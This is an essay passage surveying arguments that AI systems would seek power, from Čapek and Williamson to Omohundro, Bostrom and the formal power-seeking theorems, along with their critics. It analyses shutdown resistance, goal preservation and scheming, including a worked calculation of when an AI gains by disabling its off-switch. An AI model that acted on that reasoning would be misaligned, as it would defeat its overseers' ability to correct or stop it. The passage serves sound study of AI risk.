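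The newts' need for space is still real. They multiply, they depend on shallow water, and History Today's account of the novel also describes a shortage of living space before the demands begin. Schultze may want to be a great conqueror, but he didn't invent the shortage his followers fight over, and in this novel his ambition and their need both favor expansion.

Hatred finally appears between the newts themselves. The author's inner voice asks whether they might destroy each other, and the idea excites him. He imagines the Atlantic newts despising the eastern ones as savages, and the eastern newts fanatically hating the Atlantic ones as imperialists. The two sides go to war over an insult, poison the oceans and die out. Čapek could write a war of resentment, and he gave it to creatures who had learned from people how history is made, but he didn't need resentment to explain why the newts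 flooded the continents.

#### How far the newts resemble machines

In several respects the newts play the role that robots play in other stories. People spread them around the world for profit, train them, give them tools and then depend on them. X complains that they have taken only what is practical and technical from human civilisation and ignored everything playful or without purpose. Young Rossum simplified the human being in much the same way when he designed the first robots. The newts also come to control the supplies and weapons needed to stop them.

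But the newts are animals, and they need more coastline because they breed in shallow water and their numbers are growing. A machine would need resources only if its goal called for them, so *The War with the Newts* can't show that machines in general would come into conflict with people over resources. The newts are also a single species with one set of needs. Supporting the modern claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things requires more than one example.

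The form of the conflict carries over. If a group is capable enough and badly wants the place where people live, it can destroy them without having anything against them. Čapek also shows how this might happen with plenty of warning. Twenty years after the war begins, a fifth of the world's land is under water and factories are still supplying the newts with explosives. When the author's inner voice asks whether anyone could stop them, the author answers that it might be possible if only newts were fighting people, but there is no way to stop people from fighting people.

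### Two later answers

In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Isaac Asimov recalled that as a young reader in the 1930s he had grown tired of stories in which somebody creates a robot and the robot destroys him. He blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* He was writing some thirty years later and gave no count, so his account is better evidence of what annoyed him than of what most robot stories were like.

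Asimov's objection was mainly about engineering. People put handles on knives and insulation around electric wires, and he expected the builders of robots to take similar care. In his own stories, the builders give robots the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

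This is a fair criticism of Hamilton, whose Detmold equips the brain he built with arms, eyes and an education, but no safeguards. It works less well against *The War with the Newts*, in which people understand the danger but keep supplying explosives because they fear what their neighbours will do if they stop. Asimov assumed that the makers would want to be careful and would be free to act on that wish.

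In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the safeguard itself causes the harm. An inventor named Sledge, horrified by a war that his own discoveries made possible, has built robots called humanoids and ordered them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, which is close to Asimov's first two laws. When the humanoids reach the small town where the story is set, they do all the work perfectly. They also forbid driving, sports, sharp tools and almost everything else that might hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

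The humanoids don't resent anybody, and nothing suggests that they enjoy being in charge. They take control because people who control their own lives sometimes get hurt. They treat Sledge as a threat because he tries to destroy the central machine that directs them, which would leave mankind unprotected. When he fails, they operate on him too, and he wakes up cheerful and full of praise for them. The instrumental explanation fits the humanoids better than it fits Hamilton's brain, because Williamson says what their goal is and each step towards power serves it. Many people would have approved of that goal. Treating the humanoids kindly wouldn't help, since nobody has treated them badly, and Sledge, who understands them best, gave them the order himself.

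## Why might a machine seek power without hating anyone?

Williamson's humanoids take control because they can't carry out their order without it. The modern argument about AI extends this reasoning from one order to almost any goal. A machine whose only aim is to play chess, fetch coffee or calculate the decimals of pi could have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers developed the argument over about sixty years. The earliest versions explain how machines might gain control, but not why they would seek it.

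### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, a prospect Samuel Butler had raised in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing gives the machines no motive. Like Busman in *R.U.R.*, he seems to assume that whoever is more capable will end up in charge.

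The American mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to describing a motive in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagines a machine that plans a war as a game scored in points. If the scoring rules don't match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival. Wiener compares this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. He warns that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they meant. The broom endangers the apprentice without malice, but it doesn't seek power either, because it does nothing to keep the sorcerer from stopping it.

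I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the term "intelligence explosion" to a paper he wrote in 1965. Good's proposal made the danger look more serious, because people could probably stop a badly behaved machine of ordinary ability, but it didn't explain why a machine would behave badly.

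Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of the nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Someone commits it by reasoning that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky finds the same fallacy in the inference that AI would wipe out humanity because it could, which skips the step of showing that the machine would choose to.

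People tend to fill this gap with human motives, often without noticing. Yudkowsky recalls old science fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. He also describes a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Readers still thought of it in strongly human terms. The experiment isn't evidence of how a real machine would behave, but it is a reason to be suspicious of how easily a resentful robot comes to mind. In the chapter's best-known line, Yudkowsky instead writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

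In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He lists several "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them: self-improvement, rational choice, protection of the machine's goals, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he likens the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though his argument doesn't depend on any human trait.

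The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Bostrom claims that these would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It is weaker than Omohundro's claim, which covers almost every sufficiently powerful AI system.

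### The steps of the argument

Put together from these sources, the argument has six conditions:

1. A machine chooses its actions according to how well they serve a goal.
2. The goal concerns the world outside the machine and takes time to achieve.
3. For most goals of this kind, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the same goal, to become more able and to have more resources.
4. The machine is capable enough to work this out and has some opportunity to act on it.
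5. People might switch it off or change its goal, or they are using resources that it could use.
6. The machine's goal gives too little weight to what those people want.

If all six hold, the machine has a reason to act against people. Whether it acts depends on what it would lose by trying and how likely it is to succeed.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the case for staying in operation. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep itself from being turned off, because it can't play while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. It has no built-in survival instinct, but it still has a reason to survive, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By this reasoning, Domin should have taken little comfort from robots that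 don't cling to life. Sulla is willing to let somebody cut her open because nothing she wants depends on her surviving. A robot with a job to finish might be just as unafraid of death and still resist being turned off.

Self-preservation doesn't serve every goal. A program whose final goal is to erase everything on an old computer, including itself, has no reason to outlive the task. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so a particular copy may not matter to the agent as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent that expected its replacement to do the job equally well would have little reason to resist being replaced.

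An agent has a reason to keep its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro's chess robot is in a similar position when somebody tries to change its goal so that it will play checkers too. By its current goal, time spent on checkers is time lost to chess. If this is right, anyone who plans to switch on a capable machine first and correct its goals later has a serious problem.

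Goal preservation also has exceptions. Bostrom points out that an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate has good reason to let its other goals change. People sometimes choose such a change, as when they decide to have a child they expect to love but don't yet value.

Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with another exception. An agent in a conflict might gain by adopting the goal of punishing anyone who harms it, even when the punishment sets back its other goals, and by letting its opponents see that it has done so. The threat deters them because the agent would carry it out. Such a machine would retaliate for past wrongs much as a resentful one would, although it adopted the goal by calculation and might feel nothing. Revenge by a machine would therefore not show which explanation is correct.

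Greater ability helps with almost any project, since a better planner wastes less and sees more opportunities. Omohundro expects capable machines to rewrite their own software and to treat any barrier to this as a problem to solve. If designers gave a machine something like nausea at the thought of altering its code, it might build a second machine to make the changes.

Omohundro also expects machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel for no gain. He concludes that self-improving systems will come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory, which gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom is more doubtful, because an agent that nobody is trying to exploit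 may lose very little through inconsistency, and making its beliefs consistent takes effort.

More ability isn't always worth having. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers may also need less intelligence of its own. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

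Resources come last on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Goals as different as counting grains of sand and playing chess both require energy, matter, space and time. Unlike Čapek's newts, a machine could want land or electricity for nearly any goal. Even a modest goal may not limit how much it seeks. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them repeatedly, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. This follows only if checking sacrifices nothing else the agent cares about and no other action would serve its goals better.

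An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, another example from the LessWrong Wiki, would not try to acquire more. Resources would also not be worth pursuing for an agent that lacked the technology to use them, or whose rivals had already taken everything within reach.

Most of these exceptions look contrived, which may be why convergence seems so plausible. But developers don't pick goals at random, so they may be likely to produce a goal that is rare among all imaginable ones. Researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power, and critics dispute what the proofs establish.

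### Could a brilliant machine have a pointless goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine clever enough to outwit everybody could still devote itself to calculating the decimals of pi. The argument that machines might seek power needs something like this thesis, because instrumental convergence only explains what an agent would do in pursuit of a goal, not which goal it would have. If great intelligence reliably brought good goals with it, the most capable machines would also be the safest.

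Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill doesn't determine which ends an agent has. He draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could be extremely good at getting what he wants, whether or not he is rational.

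Bostrom acknowledges some limits to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, and it allows for a superintelligence that cares deeply about human welfare, one that counts sand, or one that wants revenge.

Bostrom's argument removes the reason to expect revenge from an artificial mind. He suggests that an intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders, as we do, because evolution would have shaped its motives. An artificial mind need not care about free-riders at all. By this reasoning, the resentment of Čapek's robots, who denounce people as parasites, would be unsurprising in an evolved creature but is unexplained in a manufactured one.

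Bostrom also thought that a machine with a simple final goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That now looks less certain, because it isn't obvious how training on human writing would give a language model a single goal like calculating the digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this guess, but the guess made pointless goals seem likely, not just possible.

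The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the prediction that AI will surpass people and escape their control relies on *general* intelligence, the broad ability that people have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a fixed goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises, and if it stays the same, they think one premise must be false, because a generally intelligent machine could question its goal and a merely instrumental one wouldn't become a superintelligence beyond human control. They accept that an instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

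One reply is that broad instrumental skill is enough to gain power. Deceiving a guard, running a business and noticing that somebody is about to switch it off all draw on prediction and planning, and a machine could do them well without being able to tell a worthwhile goal from a silly one. Another reply is that a machine can think about a goal without giving it up. If it asked itself whether to keep calculating pi, it would need some standard for its answer, and its existing standard favours continuing. The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the original argument against Müller and Cannon in a paper that same year.

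These replies show that a powerful machine with a bad goal is possible, but a broadly capable machine might still not keep its first goal. People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them, usually because they have several that conflict, and a machine whose training left it with a jumble of aims might do the same.

### When resistance pays

A small calculation shows how the argument works without feelings. Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish one task. If people leave it running, it finishes with probability *p* = 0.9. The probability that someone will switch it off first is *s* = 0.2. The machine can try to disable the switch before it knows whether anyone will use it. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, people notice and turn the machine off. The attempt also lowers the machine's score by *c* = 0.01, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1.

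A machine that leaves the switch alone finishes with probability (1 − *s*)*p*, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The value of resisting is *qp* − *c*. So the machine resists when

*qp* − *c* > (1 − *s*)*p*.

If the attempt is almost sure to work, with *q* = 0.99, resisting is worth 0.891 − 0.01 = 0.881. This is more than 0.72, so the machine resists. With *q* = 0.5, resisting is worth 0.44, so the machine leaves the switch alone. It resists only when *q* is above about 0.81.

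This sum includes opportunity, as *q*, but not hatred or love of life. A machine that behaves when *q* is 0.5 and attacks the switch when *q* is 0.99 has the same goal and the same attitude to people in both cases, so its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do later. Busman was right that a change in strength can start a revolt, but it can do so only among machines with a goal that people might frustrate.

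If somebody is already reaching for the switch, *s* is 1 and doing nothing has an expected value of zero. Resisting is then the better choice whenever *qp* is greater than *c*, which here means whenever resistance has a better than one in ninety chance of success. A machine that complied when interference was unlikely and resistance had a 0.5 chance of success would therefore resist at the same odds once interference was certain.

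The sum can also favour obedience. If the machine cared about doing what people told it, it would count disobedience as a loss, which would raise *c*. Even with *q* at 0.99, resisting stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 0.171. The machine only has to value obedience enough to outweigh what it would gain by resisting, which can be less than it values its task.

All this assumes that the machine knows about the switch. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, bases an objection to Omohundro on this assumption. A chess program searches among possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that set. More computing power would help it find better moves, but protecting its power cable isn't a move in chess. On this view, anyone who supposes that the program would act outside its search space misunderstands its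 goal.

The objection is right about ordinary chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would not have resisted being unplugged mid-game. But the objection is much weaker for the systems Omohundro was discussing, which model the world and plan in it. A language model that controls a computer can sometimes copy a file or change a setting that affects whether it keeps running. Only experiments can show whether it would do so for the reason Omohundro gives.

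### How likely is a catastrophe?

In a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), attacked the premise that AI would not be "automatically nice". He replied that nobody is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose.

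Instrumental convergence explains how an AI could be dangerous without anyone having made it nasty, which answers part of the question. Caplan is still right to ask how likely that is, because a reason to seek power can be real and still be outweighed by other reasons, or apply to a kind of machine that nobody builds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to put numbers on the whole chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining or losing power would mean for those plans. He then gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming in each case that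 the earlier ones hold:

- By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build such systems: 65%.
- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage: 65%.
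- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- The loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The numbers are Carlsmith's careful judgements, not measurements. If the first two premises were certain, the product would still be only about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can avoid making systems that seek power and whether people could stop such systems in time. Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third premise, because it explains why a system with a slightly wrong goal might seek power. Carlsmith needs separate evidence for how often training produces a wrong goal and how strongly a system would pursue one.

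Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger is far greater. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their case depends less on somebody choosing a foolish goal than Bostrom's pi example does. They argue that a modern AI's goals come out of its training, so it may come to want things that resemble what its trainers rewarded only while it stays in its training environment. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence with such strange preferences would probably prefer to use the planet for something other than supporting people.

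This also changes Wiener's warning. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, rejects the idea that an AI would blindly carry out its task like a runaway lawn mower. An AI that predicts the world well would know what its operators meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it not to care. They cite Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov without any passion for chess, as evidence that a machine can compete fiercely without feeling anything. If they are right, the common reply that machines have no natural urge to dominate does not refute their argument, which never relied on such an urge.

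They are just as firm in rejecting the claim that future AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for being worked hard without pay, even though it would support their own conclusion. They write that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness, so anyone who predicts revenge has to explain where the machine would get the desire for it. Similarly, they have to explain where an AI would get a goal that it pursues relentlessly and at any cost to people. Their answer depends on what training does to a machine, which they can't infer from convergence alone.

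## Has the power-seeking argument been proved?

Omohundro and Bostrom supported instrumental convergence with examples, but examples alone can't establish what *most* goals have in common. Since 2019, several researchers have looked for a proof and have shown that, in certain simplified worlds, most of the goals a machine might have are best served by staying in operation and keeping options open. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what "most" means here and whether anyone can infer from the results what real machines will want.

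### A world of states and rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which was published at a machine learning conference in 2021. They wrote it partly in response to researchers who suspected that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human.

They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is like a board game for one player. A state is a position in the game, and an action is a move to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. Here the reward function scores each state, and the player collects that score at every step it spends there. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. At γ = 1, only the long-run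 average reward matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

A machine's goal, in this model, is simply its reward function. Its power in a given state is how well it could do from there, on average, across many different reward functions. Turner and colleagues write this as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

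Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state *s*, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total the machine could collect starting from *s*. E is the average over the chosen range of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the machine is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

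This definition of power can overstate what a machine can do, because it assumes the machine finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version of the formula for agents that know only some of the good policies.

### Four end states

Suppose a machine has two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

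In the shutdown state, the machine collects the same reward forever. That reward is a single random number that averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. From the junction, the machine can choose the best of three end states, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The fraction in the formula cancels the effect of the discount factor γ, so the junction's power is 3/4 for any γ.

If only long-run reward counts, the machine will head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the junction is the better choice for 3 in 4 reward functions. This tendency is weaker if the machine discounts future reward, because the reward it collects at the junction then matters too. The junction's chance of being better is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 50% if the machine looks only one step ahead.

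The 3-in-4 result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the junction is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They prove that, whichever rewards one starts with, an option that leads to more end states is better in at least as many rearrangements as the alternative is.

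The theorem applies to any state in which a machine could remain forever, not just to shutdown. If a machine maximizes only its long-run average reward, any one such state is unlikely to be the best. A robot of this kind will therefore tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, although it may well pass through. Shutdown differs only in that the machine can't leave it, so a machine whose best final state is elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. Pac-Man, for example, can reach thousands of other final positions by dodging the nearest ghost, so he should dodge it under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

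The option with more power isn't always the better choice, which is some evidence that the theorem isn't true merely by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to three possible end states and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first path has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for two-thirds of reward functions, the best end state is one of the two on the more direct path, so taking the first path delays reaching it.

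Now suppose that training has made shutdown the best state in 90% of cases, so that going to the junction is best in only 10%. The theorem still holds, because it is a claim about most of four training processes, the real one and three imaginary ones that favour the workshop, the library or the garden as strongly as the real one favours shutdown. The three imaginary processes send the machine to the junction, and they make up the majority even though the developers used none of them.

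The result therefore depends on which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

### Machines that fall short of the best

Trained systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that they do with a much weaker one, that their way of making decisions is *retargetable*. This means that adjusting its settings, such as the rewards developers use in training, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* different variants that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a variant, then settings that avoid shutdown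 outnumber the others by at least *n* to 1. In the four-state case, swapping shutdown's reward with that of the workshop, the library or the garden gives three variants, so the ratio is 3 to 1.

The condition covers a machine that always picks the best outcome, one that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward, and even one that picks an outcome at random. It doesn't cover a machine that does the same thing whatever its settings. Developers might want that consistency when it comes to shutdown. If a system accepted being switched off regardless of the task they had trained it for, this theorem would give no reason to expect it to resist.

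Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning methods are more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which players rarely score. DQN, an early method for teaching a neural network to play such games, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere would not make it leave. An agent that explores better could learn to fetch a distant sword if the reward for it was high enough. On this view, lack of skill explains why the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown, and more capable agents might resist it.

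In the same game, the result depends heavily on whether the settings being rearranged attach values to actions or to final outcomes. At the start, the player has five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose he will die unless he climbs down. If the settings attach values to actions, four in five of them lead the player to do something else and die. If they attach values to final outcomes, most of them lead him to climb down, because he can reach the later rooms only by the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case more worrying but also more useful, since people generally want machines they can direct towards results.

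### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They consider every reward function under which the machine's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game where the coin always lay in the same place, this set includes rewards for collecting the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level, because the same behaviour was optimal for both during training.

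The machine then enters a new situation in which one of its actions would shut it down. It can't get back from there to any state it knew in training, so the training rewards place no limit on how much it values the states ahead. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best option, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another new state gives a goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. Provided the machine gives enough weight to later rewards, this works for each new state it could keep returning to. If there are *n* such states, then among the compatible goals that favour one choice or the other, at least *n* in every *n* + 1 lead the machine to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine states.

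This argument comes closer to predicting what real machines will do, but it needs several assumptions, listed by Krakovna and Kramar. The machine must learn a goal. Its rewards can't be negative, which excludes a machine that loses points for every step it stays on. Most importantly, training must pick the goal at random from those compatible with the machine's training.

I doubt that last assumption holds even in their own example.

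When the coin moved, the agent followed a simple rule carried over from training rather than a random new goal. A machine that had accepted shutdown in a thousand offices might also accept it in a factory, although its training rewards didn't require that. The rule that carries over can be the wrong one, as it was with the coin, so this doesn't guarantee safety. But it does mean that the share of training-compatible goals that would lead a machine to resist shutdown is a poor estimate of the chance that it will resist.

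### Does counting goals tell us which are likely?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this kind of inference in a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to gain power. According to that argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers because a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while a model that isn't scheming must have a benign one. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove neural networks useless, since far more networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than fit them and succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, because training heavily favours some solutions, which simply counting the possibilities doesn't take into account.

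One answer is that engineers learned to avoid this kind of failure by running into it repeatedly, and they may get fewer attempts with a machine that hides its aims. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't repair the counting argument. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments and limits them to cases "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Developers work hard to supply such a reason, and the dispute is about how well they succeed.

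Training might also make power-seeking goals *more* likely than a count suggests. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a capable system with a bad goal would behave well in training if it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. The high rewards it earned would then strengthen the bad goal. In terms of the four end states, developers might reward the machine for choosing shutdown while strengthening its preference for the garden. This is a conjecture about training, and the theorems neither support nor refute it.

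The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more basic problem. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes five challenges to the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) develops three of them. One is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert". A machine that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would have kept it running. The rearrangements matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them.

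Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would take a badly stated goal literally. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence of what a powerful system would do. Yudkowsky and Soares already expect a dangerous AI to understand what its operators want and not care.

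Turner had his own doubts early on. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he conceded that one link he had drawn between the two was "a bit tautological" and softened his language. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a very powerful AI. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he thinks the later work on retargetability is more likely to apply to real training.

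He gives part of his reason in a footnote to the paper with Tadepalli. Rewards change the connections inside a network, but the finished network need not be trying to maximise reward. If it isn't, the possible reward functions aren't the same as the goals a machine might have, and what is true of most reward functions may not be true of most goals.

### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad also questions what counts as an option. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can move among freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-state example, nine Dreamland states would be enough, because the best of the twelve end states would then be in Dreamland three times out of four.

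Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. If machines would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove. If a sophisticated machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, it doesn't value each state independently, and the original count of reasons to avoid shutdown is no longer convincing either.

The second choice is surely right. We shouldn't expect a coffee-fetching robot to prefer Dreamland because it contains nine kinds of sheep. But Dreamland doesn't give the robot a reason to accept shutdown, since it can't fetch coffee from there either. Thorstad has found a serious fault in the counting, but this doesn't affect Russell's simpler point that a machine must be running to do most tasks.

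### A version that doesn't count states

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the convergence claim in a way that mostly avoids this problem. He asks which probability distributions over final outcomes an agent could still bring about. The agent picks whatever serves its goal best on average, and its goal is random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

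If one action leaves open everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first action widens its possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even with some disadvantage or risk. Survival often fits the first pattern, because a surviving machine could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Dreamland doesn't fit, because a machine that goes there gives up everything outside. Tarsney treats information in a similar way to survival, because a machine can always ignore what it has learned.

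The result gets much weaker when the available outcomes differ. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first path leads to a fixed lottery over three outcomes. The second offers a choice between two lotteries, both of which move some probability from outcome one to outcome two. The second path offers more choice and, by a definition that allows relabelling, more power. But an agent will prefer the second path only if it prefers outcome two to outcome one, and the chance of that is 50% if its goal is random.

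In most real decisions, choosing one option means giving up something that another would have kept. For example, a machine that fights its operators may stay switched on but lose their help. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may have little predictive value unless one knows something about the machine's goals. He makes an exception for machines with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because a machine that could bring about almost anything would give up very little by seeking power.

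### From some power to all of it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from random desires and finds that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, because such power would be useful by definition and a proof of its usefulness would be uninformative. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but still informative, because they show that an agent would give something up to gain more power.

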